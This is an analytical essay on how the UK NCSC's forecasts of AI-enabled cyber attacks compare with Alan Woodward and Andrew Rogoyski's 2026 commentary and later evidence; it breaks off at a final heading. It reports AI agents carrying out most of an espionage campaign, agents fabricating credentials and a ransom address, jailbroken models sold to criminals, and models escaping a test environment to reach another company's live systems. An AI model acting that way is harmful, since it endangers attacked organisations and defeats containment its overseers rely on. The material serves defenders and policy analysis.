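# Alan Woodward on the UK National Cyber Security Centre's assessments of AI and cyber threats

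## The January 2024 assessment and Woodward's record of comment

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, that advises government, business and the public on cyber security. On 24 January 2024, the NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, a short forecast of how artificial intelligence would affect cyber attacks over the next two years. The agency has updated its judgement several times since.

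Alan Woodward is a professor at the University of Surrey's Surrey Centre for Cyber Security and often comments in public on cyber attacks and AI. His main written contribution on this subject is *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a joint paper with Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI, which draws on several of the NCSC's later publications. The NCSC relies partly on secret intelligence and publishes its conclusions without the evidence, so neither journalists nor academics outside government can check them. When the agency issues a warning, though, an academic like Woodward can tell journalists whether it fits what is publicly known.

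### How the NCSC made the forecast

NCSC Assessment, a team that combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic research and open sources, produced the January 2024 assessment. It consists of a list of key judgements, eleven numbered points, a table and a glossary, with no footnotes or named incidents. It gives the analysts' conclusions and how probable they thought them, but not what they based them on. Tech Monitor reported that when the NCSC issued a follow-up in May 2025, the minister Pat McFadden said the government was "declassifying an intelligence assessment". The 2024 document also reads like a declassified intelligence assessment.

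The assessment covers only what attackers can do with AI, a narrower subject than its title might suggest. It leaves out attacks on AI tools themselves and the risks of building AI into other systems. The agency had touched on the second of these five months earlier in a post, *Exercise caution building off LLMs* (David C, 2023), which advised organisations to treat the large language models behind chatbots as they would beta software, and not to let them handle customers' transactions.

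The assessment's two-year horizon runs to January 2026, but some of its judgements cover different or less exact periods. Several run "to 2025", which could mean the start or the end of that year, and one covers the next eighteen months. Advanced uses of AI are judged unlikely only before 2025, so a sophisticated AI-run attack in autumn 2025 would not contradict that judgement, even though it would fall within the two-year horizon.

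The NCSC also assumed that no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI" would occur in the period. Its glossary defines this as an advanced system with a transformative impact on society, and gives artificial general intelligence as an example. The NCSC said the assumption needed watching, since a breakthrough could change how attackers develop malware and exploits for zero-days (flaws that have no fix yet). The forecast is therefore conditional, but the NCSC set no threshold for a breakthrough. Someone who thinks AI advanced faster than the NCSC expected could argue either that the forecast was wrong or that a breakthrough had occurred and the forecast no longer applied. I see nothing in the text that would settle the argument.

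The analysts expected defenders' use of AI to offset some of the effect, and said more research was needed to work out how much.

British intelligence analysts use a scale called the probability yardstick, which assigns fixed probability ranges to words such as "likely". The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, whose office sets standards for analysts across government, maintains the scale. The ranges below come from the yardstick, and the examples come from the January 2024 assessment.

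| Term | Probability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% or more | Capable groups will sell AI-enabled tools to anyone willing to pay |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | AI summaries will help attackers pick out the data most worth stealing |
| Likely | 55–75% | Criminals' use of AI to gain access will add to the global ransomware threat |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Highly capable states hold enough malware to train a model that writes malware able to evade current filters |
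| Unlikely | 25–35% | Attackers will achieve the more advanced uses of AI before 2025 |

Two of these terms can mislead an ordinary reader. "Realistic possibility" means just below even odds, though it sounds more remote. "Unlikely" means a chance of between a quarter and a third, so if advanced AI attacks had arrived early, that would have been only modest evidence against the NCSC's assessment. The Record's *British intelligence warns AI will cause surge in ransomware volume and impact* described "almost certain" as the highest confidence rating that British analysts use, but the yardstick measures how likely an event is, not how good the evidence is.

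### What the NCSC expected

The NCSC's headline judgement was that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks. Volume rises because AI makes it easier to break in, by helping attackers research targets faster and write phishing emails without the spelling and translation mistakes that used to give them away. Impact rises because attackers who have copied a large number of files can use AI to find the valuable ones quickly, then train models on the stolen data. The NCSC expected each successful theft to supply data that makes later operations faster and more precise.

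The analysts thought the threat up to 2025 would come from the "evolution and enhancement" of existing methods, not from new kinds of attack. AI would probably help with writing malware, finding vulnerabilities and lateral movement (getting from the first compromised machine to others on the same network), but in the near term all three would still depend on human experts. Any limited gain in these areas would go mostly to attackers who were already capable.

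The NCSC's reason was largely about data. Training a model to produce malware that evades security filters takes a good stock of exploit code, which few groups have. The need for expertise, equipment, time and money reduced the number of capable groups further. This reasoning is strongest if serious attackers have to train their own models. The NCSC recognised this weakness and judged it a realistic possibility that these barriers would matter less as more sophisticated models spread. In hindsight, that caveat deserved more prominence. By May 2025 the agency was almost certain that most groups outside the most capable states would concentrate on using or repurposing commercial and open-source models.

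The NCSC also expected the gains to be uneven, and a table in the assessment sets out how. Its columns are three kinds of attacker:

- highly capable states
- a middle group of capable states, companies that sell hacking tools to states, and organised criminals
- less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals and hacktivists

Five of the table's rows are stages or elements of an attack: reconnaissance (researching a target to find ways in), social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information or access), tools such as malware and exploits, lateral movement, and exfiltration (stealing data). Each cell gives the "uplift", the NCSC's word for how much AI improves one type of attacker's ability at one task. The scale runs from minimal to moderate to "uplift" to "significant uplift", so an unqualified "uplift" ranks above a moderate one. The cells record the change in an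 attacker's ability, not the level of skill reached, so a novice with a large uplift may still be far less dangerous than a state team with a small one.

The NCSC's test of its forecast was whether cyber operations became more numerous, more complex and more damaging, which would indicate that attackers were using AI effectively. The number of attacks is a weak indicator because it was already rising before the forecast period began, so a further rise would not by itself show that AI was responsible. The Record cited figures from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, showing 874 ransomware attacks on British organisations in the first three quarters of 2023, compared with 739 in the whole of 2022.

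### The later NCSC publications

The NCSC published its first full update, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, on 7 May 2025. It now expected the most significant development to come from AI-assisted discovery and exploitation of software flaws, though it still thought fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027. The update replaced the earlier assumption of no breakthrough with the remark that "technical surprise is likely".

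On 30 March 2026 the agency published a blog post, "Why cyber defenders need to be ready for frontier AI", about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the agency reported that in eighteen months the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company network to completing more than half of it. Unlike the earlier assessments, which relied on intelligence that readers could not see, the post gave a measured result.

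The NCSC published a second update, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, in autumn 2026. It covers current trends and projects the threat to 2028. The agency's annual review, published on 3 November, also contains projections to 2028. Constantin (2026) reports in *NCSC annual review* that the NCSC considers it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by that year.

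In December 2026, the NCSC published Peter Haigh's post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Its subtitle states that the "unrelenting progress" of frontier models changes the risk calculation for all organisations. The "major step change" in the title contrasts with the January 2024 assessment, in which analysts expected existing methods to improve and advanced uses to remain limited to a few actors.

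### What Woodward has published

There is no known comment by Woodward on the January 2024 assessment or on the NCSC's 2023 warning about chatbots. His two relevant statements, both written jointly with Rogoyski, date from August and September 2026, more than two and a half years after the assessment. They cannot be treated as reactions to the original forecast, and they do not show which of the two men contributed a particular view.

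The August paper mentions the NCSC repeatedly, but its main concern is access to frontier AI rather than the agency's forecasts. Woodward and Rogoyski wrote it after the US Commerce Department required the AI developer Anthropic, on 12 June 2026, to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. It restored international access to the more widely used one on 1 July. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of a country's cyber defence, and that a foreign government can now take it away. According to the University of Surrey's summary of 27 August, their advice includes running frontier AI locally to protect against a "foreign kill switch", since competing head-to-head with the United States and China is all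 but impossible.

The paper's review of attack and defence uses NCSC material as evidence. It cites the March 2026 test results to show how quickly models are improving. It also cites a blog post and a conference speech, both from April 2026, by Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive. The blog post was first published as a letter in the *Financial Times*. The review also describes Cyber Shield, an NCSC blueprint in which cooperating AI agents would find weaknesses and defend systems in real time. All the NCSC material in the review dates from March 2026 or later.

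One passage in the paper covers the same ground as the January 2024 assessment. Woodward and Rogoyski write that, in the known cases before 2025, attackers mostly used large language models as assistants to write more convincing phishing emails, speed up work on malware, translate text and research targets. This is close to what the NCSC had predicted, but they were describing past events, which is much easier to get right than a forecast. The paper's agreement with the newer NCSC publications should also carry less weight, because Woodward and Rogoyski take their figures from the agency and so are not an independent check on them.

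The second statement is a short commentary by Woodward and Rogoyski, *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions over how frontier models are trained*, dated 1 September 2026. They were responding to Anthropic's account of cyber incidents involving its Claude models. They called the account more candid than most, but objected to phrases such as "motivated reasoning", which in their view attribute intentions to software and could mislead or alarm the public. Their criticism concerned Anthropic's description of its own models, not an NCSC forecast.

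## Whether AI makes less-skilled attackers more dangerous

On most rows of the NCSC's 2024 table, novices, its least-skilled group of attackers, gain at least as much from AI as anyone else.

| Stage | Novices | Capable states, firms selling to states, organised crime | Highly capable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Uplift | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift |
| Social engineering | Significant uplift (from low base) | Uplift | Uplift |
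| Tools | Moderate uplift (from low base) | Minimal uplift | Realistic possibility of uplift |
| Lateral movement | No uplift | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift |
| Exfiltration | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The NCSC did not explain each cell, but most of the reasoning is easy to infer. Beginners gain more than professional teams in reconnaissance because the professionals already knew how to research a target. Much the same is true of social engineering, and the NCSC noted that attackers already largely don't need to build their own models for such work because public ones are available. Every group in the table gains equally in exfiltration, since a quick summary of stolen files helps anyone who has some. Novices gain nothing only in lateral movement, which the analysts thought would still need human experts.

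The entry for tools shows a bigger gain for novices than for organised criminals, which is odd because the NCSC expected already capable attackers to benefit most. Perhaps the analysts had in mind tools that novices buy, since they predict in the same table that the middle group "will proliferate AI-enabled tools to novice cyber actors".

The words "from low base" matter because a novice can improve a lot and still be much less effective than a professional. Suppose, for illustration, that a novice's phishing emails fool one recipient in a thousand and a professional's fool one in fifty. If AI makes the novice five times better and does nothing for the professional, the professional is still four times as effective. An attack also takes several steps, so a novice who steals more passwords but cannot get past the first machine has not gained much. The NCSC accordingly predicted that entry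 would become easier for this group and that more devices and accounts would be compromised as a result. These limited break-ins can still lead to serious crime, because brokers already sell access to networks, and a ransomware group can take over where the novice got stuck.

### The trade in AI attack tools

The NCSC also thought novices could become more dangerous by buying AI-enabled tools. In May 2025 it said skilled criminals would get around the safeguards on commercial AI models and on AI-enabled penetration-testing tools (software for authorised attacks on one's own systems), then offer the result "as a service". But it expected customers to improve only from a low base, and only in opportunistic information gathering and disruption.

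A market for specialised AI products did develop, but the products seem to have mattered less than their advertising suggested. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, examined 97,895 cybercrime forum threads from November 2022 to December 2025. Sellers regularly promoted "Dark AI", chatbots without safeguards sold under names such as WormGPT, and many users asked for free access. The researchers found very little discussion of whether these products were useful. Most of the adoption they saw involved mainstream AI products.

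By 2026 criminals were also trading access to those mainstream products. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes brokers who sell stolen API keys, the credentials that let a program use a paid model at the owner's expense. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (July 2026) reports that underground marketplaces sell jailbroken models and AI hacking services. Aaron Walton of the security company Expel told Axios that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because open-source models require expertise and computing power. So the NCSC was right that AI capability would be for sale, but a novice can often use a commercial model without a skilled criminal's help.

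### Better novices or rented labour

That is closer to what Woodward and Rogoyski argue in the Surrey paper. They write that work which once needed teams of experienced operators can now run continuously and in parallel for "fairly unsophisticated actors renting a capable model". They also argue that skilled labour has been the main limit on the number of attacks, and that this limit "is dissolving".

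Woodward and Rogoyski agree with the NCSC's 2024 view that AI will increase the volume of attacks and that people without much skill will be able to buy the means to carry them out. But the NCSC describes novices carrying out attacks with some help, whereas Woodward and Rogoyski describe the model doing much of the work. If they are right, the NCSC's "no uplift" entry for lateral movement no longer holds, because finding a way through a network is the kind of skilled labour they think AI is replacing. The NCSC had not gone that far even in May 2025, when it expected skilled people to remain involved in advanced attacks until 2027.

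Bruce Schneier, a writer on security, makes a similar argument in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, July 2026). He compares today's AI users to "script kiddies", the hackers' name for people who run attack tools they do not understand. Those tools increased the number of possible attackers without making their users more skilled, and Schneier expects AI to do the same on a much larger scale. He adds that AI systems still do better when skilled people use them.

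"Dissolving" could mean that skilled groups need fewer people, or that unskilled people no longer need a skilled group. Either would increase the number of attacks, but only the second would make novices much more dangerous. Woodward and Rogoyski give no source for the sentence about labour, so its support has to come from the cases elsewhere in their paper, chiefly an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025.

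### The November 2025 espionage campaign

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers used the company's coding agent against roughly thirty organisations and broke into a handful. The AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, from researching targets to sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from research to a break-in. In one sequence Anthropic describes, the AI worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

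This is good evidence that AI can replace labour, but much weaker evidence about what novices can do with it, because Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and called the operation well-resourced and professionally coordinated. The group used mostly standard open-source hacking tools, but it built its own software to connect them to the model and keep track of the operation, which probably took some skill.

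The AI also made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. A beginner may be less able than a professional to spot such errors. Anthropic nonetheless concluded that less experienced groups could now "potentially" mount large attacks of this kind, but this was a forecast, and the campaign had not demonstrated it.

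The forecast looked more accurate a few months later. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a study for Anthropic, compared this group with other users the company had banned. The group had used 30 recognised attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users had each used, but it stood out for the software around the model, which let the AI carry out one stage after another. That software was the hardest part of the campaign to copy in 2025, but by September 2026 Anthropic was reporting that anyone could download public frameworks that do much of the same job.

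### Kolochenko's objection

Ilia Kolochenko, chief executive of the security company ImmuniWeb, objected to the NCSC's warning when it came out in 2024. He said in TechFinitive's *UK law enforcement agency issues warning about AI-aided ransomware* that people were overestimating generative AI's effect on the growth of cybercrime, "to put it mildly". Most cybercrime groups had already used some form of AI for years, he argued, so language models were unlikely to transform their work. Models could write phishing emails and primitive malware, but could not launder a victim's payment or set up servers that withstand takedown attempts. Would-be criminals could already rent ransomware as a service. Those who tried to build a ransomware business on AI without the skills or contacts would mostly fail and be arrested, he said.

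His first point concerns established groups, so we can infer little from it about newcomers. Later evidence better supports his point about rented ransomware. If a beginner can already get a working tool from someone else, help with writing a new one adds little. Hughes and colleagues found that low-skilled users on the forums saw little use in AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts, and that the people who benefited were mostly skilled already. Their later data, which run to July 2026, show wide adoption, but the tools still worked well only for users with existing skills.

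There is also some evidence for what he said about money. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly 68,000 posts and 305,000 comments on fraud from Dread, a forum on the Tor anonymity network, up to January 2026. Generative AI came up widely in communities that share hacking knowledge and techniques, but rarely in those concerned with carrying out fraud and laundering the proceeds. Forum posts are an imperfect guide to what criminals do, and successful launderers have good reason to keep quiet. But in Anthropic's September 2026 cases, too, people were still heavily involved in choosing targets and turning stolen data into money.

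The claim about infrastructure has held up less well. In one of those cases, a Russian espionage operator used AI to register internet domains and configure servers for phishing campaigns. The operator was not a novice, but Kolochenko had thought the models could not do this kind of work.

### Low-skilled attackers in 2026

AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes the best-documented case of a less-skilled attacker. A Russian-speaking individual or small group, apparently motivated by money, compromised more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. Amazon's investigators rated the attacker's own skill as low to medium. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks and write tools, and got in by trying commonly reused passwords on devices that required only a password.

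The attacks that followed are a fair test of the NCSC's 2024 table. At several organisations the attacker went well beyond the first device and copied the network's complete database of account credentials. Once, the attacker gave an AI service a full map of a victim's internal network and asked for a plan to reach more machines. That is help with lateral movement, where the NCSC had expected novices to gain nothing. But the attacker largely failed at anything beyond the simplest automated methods. When an attack did not go to plan, the attacker could not debug it or think of another approach, and moved on to an easier target. AI let this person attack a very large number of targets but added little ability to get through the harder ones. The NCSC had predicted roughly this, though its wording hardly conveys the scale.

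The case also bears out part of Kolochenko's prediction. The attacker left plans, stolen credentials and victims' data unencrypted on a publicly accessible server, where Amazon's investigators found them. However, the victims had already been harmed by then, and AWS does not report an arrest.

An attacker's incompetence can make an attack worse for the victim. In late June 2026 an attacker known as JadePuffer used an AI agent to run most of a ransomware operation, including writing the ransom note, though CyberScoop reported that the agent did not complete every step. Crystal Morin of Sysdig, the cloud security company that reported the attack, told Axios that someone with no ransomware skills might be able to do the same. Walton was more sceptical. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026), he points out that a person was still directing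 the AI and looked distinctly unskilled. The attacker had not kept the keys needed to unlock the victim's data, and the AI may have invented the bitcoin address for payment. The attack was hopeless as a way of making money, but the victim could not recover the data even by paying.

Anthropic drew a much broader conclusion in September 2026, under the heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its most striking example is a lone French-speaking hacktivist (a politically motivated hacker) who targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and broke into at least 14, using stolen API keys. This person clearly did the work of several people, but it is much less clear that they were unskilled, since the campaign involved a custom scanning tool and a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress. Anthropic does not establish what the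 hacktivist could have done without AI. Another case involved two Chinese undergraduates, but they were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Anthropic also says that it chose notable and novel cases, not typical ones.

Hughes and colleagues are wary of case studies from security companies in general, which have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. I think that is a good reason not to generalise from JadePuffer or the hacktivist, though it does not make the cases untrue. Companies that run the models can also see things that researchers who study forums cannot.

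Anthropic's broadest data come from Guru and colleagues, who studied 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half to 56 per cent in the second, and more low- and mid-skilled users were asking for help during live attacks. Technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score. But only 54 accounts (6.5 per cent) used AI for lateral movement, so the NCSC's doubts about that stage still fitted most attackers. The score measures how worrying the misuse is, not whether an attack succeeded, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

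The 2026 evidence shows that some people with limited skill can now attack far more targets than they could have alone, and occasionally do serious damage, but not how many such people there are or whether most beginners have become capable attackers. Woodward and Rogoyski's claim about skilled labour therefore seems right about how much one operator can do, but unproven as an explanation of how many attacks take place.

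"Skill" may be too simple a measure. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports on an in-person hacking contest in which participants could use AI. People with little contest experience but a lot of experience with AI achieved competitive scores, while those with moderate contest experience who were new to AI solved few of the challenges. A contest has clear goals and no risk of arrest, so the result may not carry over to crime. But some people whom the NCSC's table would class as novices may be quite skilled at using AI models.

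## How far AI speeds up attacks and whether defenders can keep pace

AI also saves attackers time, whatever their skill. In January 2024 the NCSC warned that the time between the release of a security update and the first attacks on machines without it was already shrinking. The agency judged it highly likely that AI would shorten this time further by making the search for vulnerable devices "quicker and more precise".

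### The race to install an update

Publishing an update protects the customers who install it, but it also tells attackers where to look. The race usually goes like this:

1. A supplier learns of a flaw and releases an update that fixes it.
2. Attackers compare the old and new versions of the software. The lines that changed point to the flaw.
3. They write an exploit, a piece of code that uses the flaw to get in.
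4. They search the internet for machines still running the old version and pick out those worth attacking.
5. They break in.

Meanwhile, each defender has to find every copy of the software, test the update, schedule downtime and install it. If attackers need ten days and a company needs seven, the company is safe. If AI cuts the attackers' time to three days, the same company is exposed for four days, even though it is no slower than before.

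In 2024 the NCSC forecast that AI would make the fourth step, the search for unprotected machines, faster and more precise. Attackers would find those machines sooner and waste less effort on ones that were already up to date. The analysts expected the third step, writing the exploits, to keep depending on human experts in the near term. The window would shrink much more if AI could do that too. City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK's national infrastructure* reported that by the May 2025 update, the time from discovering a flaw to having a usable attack had already fallen to days, and that the NCSC thought AI could reduce it to hours.

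### Two tests on a simulated company

The NCSC's March 2026 post reported how far AI models could get through a whole simulated attack on their own. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the best model of early 2026 got more than halfway, completing nearly six times as many steps as the best model eighteen months earlier. A full attempt cost about £65, but no public model finished the attack. The models did badly at reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code) and at managing several processes at once. Their activity also tended to be noisy, so a watchful defender could spot it fairly easily.

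Woodward and Rogoyski seem right to treat these results as evidence of where AI's hacking ability is heading rather than of how much the models could already do. They also cite the sixfold improvement against the objection that this ability may level off, but the figure is weaker evidence than it sounds because a sixfold gain is easy to make from a base near zero. An attacker who gets only halfway through a network may also not have reached anything worth stealing.

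Their second test is a July 2026 evaluation of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 is open-weight, meaning that anyone with enough computing power can download and run it without the developer's involvement. The evaluators were Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They had the model attack a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to get through, about twenty hours' work for a human expert. Its attempts ended at step 17 on average, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models, which only their developers can run, finished six or seven times in ten.

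The March and July tests probably used the same network, though Woodward and Rogoyski do not say so. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* calls AISI's 32-step company network "The Last Ones". In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). That is consistent with the NCSC's report in March that no public model had finished. If the networks are the same, an open-weight model completed it about three months after the first closed model, though much less reliably.

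If every attempt has the same chance of success, the average number of attempts needed is one divided by that chance. The last column of the table shows the uncertainty that remains after ten attempts, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

| Model | Successes in ten attempts | Average attempts per success | Range consistent with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 10 | about 2 to 400 |
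| Strongest closed models, lower result | 6 | 1.7 | 1.1 to 3.8 |
| Strongest closed models, higher result | 7 | 1.4 | 1.1 to 2.9 |

A single success is weak evidence of Kimi K3's true success rate. The average number of steps is better evidence that it was behind. Success rates also depend on how many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) each attempt can use. AISI allowed 100 million in the tests that Yellow describes, and performance was still improving at that limit. Still, ten attempts at the March test's price of £65 each would cost only £650, which would not deter a ransomware group. An attacker may not get ten attempts at one victim, since the first noisy failure could alert them, but can try ten different victims.

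AISI describes The Last Ones as a small, weakly defended network, so these rates cannot be assumed to hold for a well-run company. The evaluators had also switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure those models' full ability. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. For an attacker using the models as normally supplied, the gap between them may therefore be smaller than in the table.

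Kimi K3 was much further behind at writing exploits. On a benchmark of 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, it never managed to run code of its choice on the target. The most capable closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws. In July 2026, then, someone using the best open-weight model had some help getting through a weak network but much less help writing exploits.

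### Security basics and unknown flaws

Woodward and Rogoyski write that the campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses: software without the latest updates, default passwords and exposed services. AI lets attackers exploit such gaps on a larger scale but "does not yet create access where cyber-hygiene is sound". They conclude that a state with limited resources would almost certainly gain more security today by spending money on basic protection of critical infrastructure than by spending it on training a national model.

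This is harder to accept given the previous paragraph of their paper, where they report Anthropic's statement that a preview of its most advanced model had, on its own, found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. No update exists for such a flaw when it is first discovered, so an organisation could install every update on the day of its release and still be exposed. Closing unused services would not help much against a browser flaw either, because the victim only has to visit a malicious page.

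These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Woodward and Rogoyski are describing what attackers had done, whereas Anthropic was describing what a model could do in its developer's hands. If the developer tells suppliers about an unknown flaw first, they can fix it in an ordinary update. Finding a flaw is also only the first step in an attack, and good monitoring may catch the intruder later. But NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* reports Anthropic's statement that Mythos Preview can turn the flaws it finds into fully working exploits, so a shortage of skilled exploit writers offers less protection than it used to.

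The paper also describes a possible counterexample from July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. The models had also obtained credentials, so this was not purely a case of AI defeating sound security, and Woodward and Rogoyski treat it mainly as a failure of containment. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* mentions that Google disrupted the first campaign to use an AI-developed exploit for an unknown flaw. "Does not yet" was a fair description of most attacks, but too strong as a general rule. The sentence also cites ageing evidence, an analysis of the Anthropic espionage campaign published in November 2025 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

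The advice to spend on security basics rather than a national model still holds, partly because a national model is such a poor alternative. Training one is extremely expensive, it would lag behind the frontier, and organisations would still have to install their own updates. A closer comparison would be between security basics and paying for an existing frontier model to search one's own systems for flaws, but Woodward and Rogoyski do not make it or give figures for either option. They do suggest that the immediate problem may be AI finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them. If so, more searching would only add to the backlog, and the money should go on fixing the flaws already found.

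### What AI can do for defenders

Defenders have also used AI successfully. Woodward and Rogoyski's best example is Big Sleep, a Google system that in July 2025 found a critical flaw in the widely used SQLite database software. Only attackers had known of the flaw, and it was fixed before they could use it. They also cite IBM's finding that organisations making extensive use of AI and automation in security save more than two million dollars per breach on average. This is weaker evidence, since organisations that can afford such tools may be better run in other ways.

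Woodward and Rogoyski see two limits on AI defence. The first is that frontier models are unreliable, hard to validate and hard to build safely into working systems. The second is unequal access. Well-funded defenders may gain, while small organisations with old systems face stronger attackers and cannot use the new tools. They argue that a country cut off from frontier AI by price, lack of infrastructure or another government's export decision is in the same position as a small organisation.

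The NCSC has been more hopeful about the eventual result. In its 2024 assessment, it expected defenders' use of AI to offset some of the threat. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, its position in 2026 is that AI can ultimately be a net positive for cyber security, provided defenders adopt it at least as fast as attackers do. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes joint work with the NCSC on how AI might help defenders harden systems, detect and investigate threats, and automate their response.

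The hope is hard to disprove because "ultimately" sets no date. It could also come true while many organisations lose out. In May 2025 the NCSC thought there would almost certainly be a "digital divide" between systems that kept pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that were more vulnerable. This is close to Woodward and Rogoyski's point about access, although they are mostly concerned with states rather than systems.

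In September 2026 Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explained why the integration problem is hard to solve. As Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), Chismon argued that an attacker's tools get a clear signal of success, because an exploit either works or does not, but defensive work often has no such signal. Defenders also work on live systems, where an update that cuts off staff's remote access, or a firewall rule that breaks a business function, can do the damage it was meant to prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

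This matters in the race to install updates, because attackers can use AI to speed up their steps with little at stake if one goes wrong, while defenders' testing and installation still wait for human approval. It also suggests that Woodward and Rogoyski put too much weight on access, which they call central to their argument, since a bank with the best model would still have Chismon's problem. Chismon recommended starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat intelligence for human analysts, and said that organisations could not wait for autonomous defence.

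### The evidence from November and December 2026

For most of the autumn, the NCSC's statements closely matched the August paper. On 3 November its chief executive, Richard Horne, said the risk was growing "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a huge scale, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). The NCSC's *Cyber chief* blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving those flaws in place. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from its annual review, judged AI highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but unlikely to change their goals. Woodward and Rogoyski had already cited Horne's April letter for much the same view, so the NCSC's agreement does not independently confirm their paper.

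Horne also noted that large suppliers were repairing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the project behind the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Successful AI defence should produce many fixes like these, but each one also starts a new race between attackers and anyone slow to install it.

At that point experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The two statements could both be true, because attackers may have begun using AI for some of what they used to do by hand, which would raise the number of AI-assisted attacks more than the total. The agency added that none of the weaknesses involved were new. Woodward and Rogoyski's August reading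 was still an accurate description of real attacks in late November.

AISI's results of 1 December are the most serious challenge to it. Its new test network, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way through. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI built the network with the security firm SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed the design. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all twelve runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all eleven runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In the March test, a failed attempt on what was probably a much easier network cost £65.

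Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 74 per cent, which would still be enough for an attacker. The set-up raises larger doubts. The models again ran with their safeguards off, and KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that nobody was defending the network, which was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration mistake also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended, though no login credentials. The runs are therefore better evidence that AI can move through a fairly well-secured network than that it can get into one from outside.

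Detection may still be the defenders' best chance. When the security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra, the model was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws but barely better at evading detection, where the two scored 52 and 51 per cent. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The NCSC also thinks attacks by the newest models would probably be detectable, but this helps only organisations that are watching for attacks and can respond in time.

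The agency said that the Zero Energy results did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But it thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that do not meet Cyber Essentials, the government-backed standard for basic protections, or the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. This evidence supports Woodward and Rogoyski's advice to put security basics first more than it supports their sentence about access. The models succeeded against a network that followed many recommended practices, but networks that neglect those practices are still the most at risk.

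Basic security has also become more demanding. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC now wants organisations to take whatever they can off the open internet and to install updates on the rest "within hours (rather than days)". It expects open-weight models to reach a comparable level during 2027, when attackers will be able to run them without a developer's safeguards. Many organisations will find it very hard to install updates within hours, because an update that hasn't been properly tested can cause the kind of outage Chismon warned about.

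## Whether the warnings are alarmist or measured

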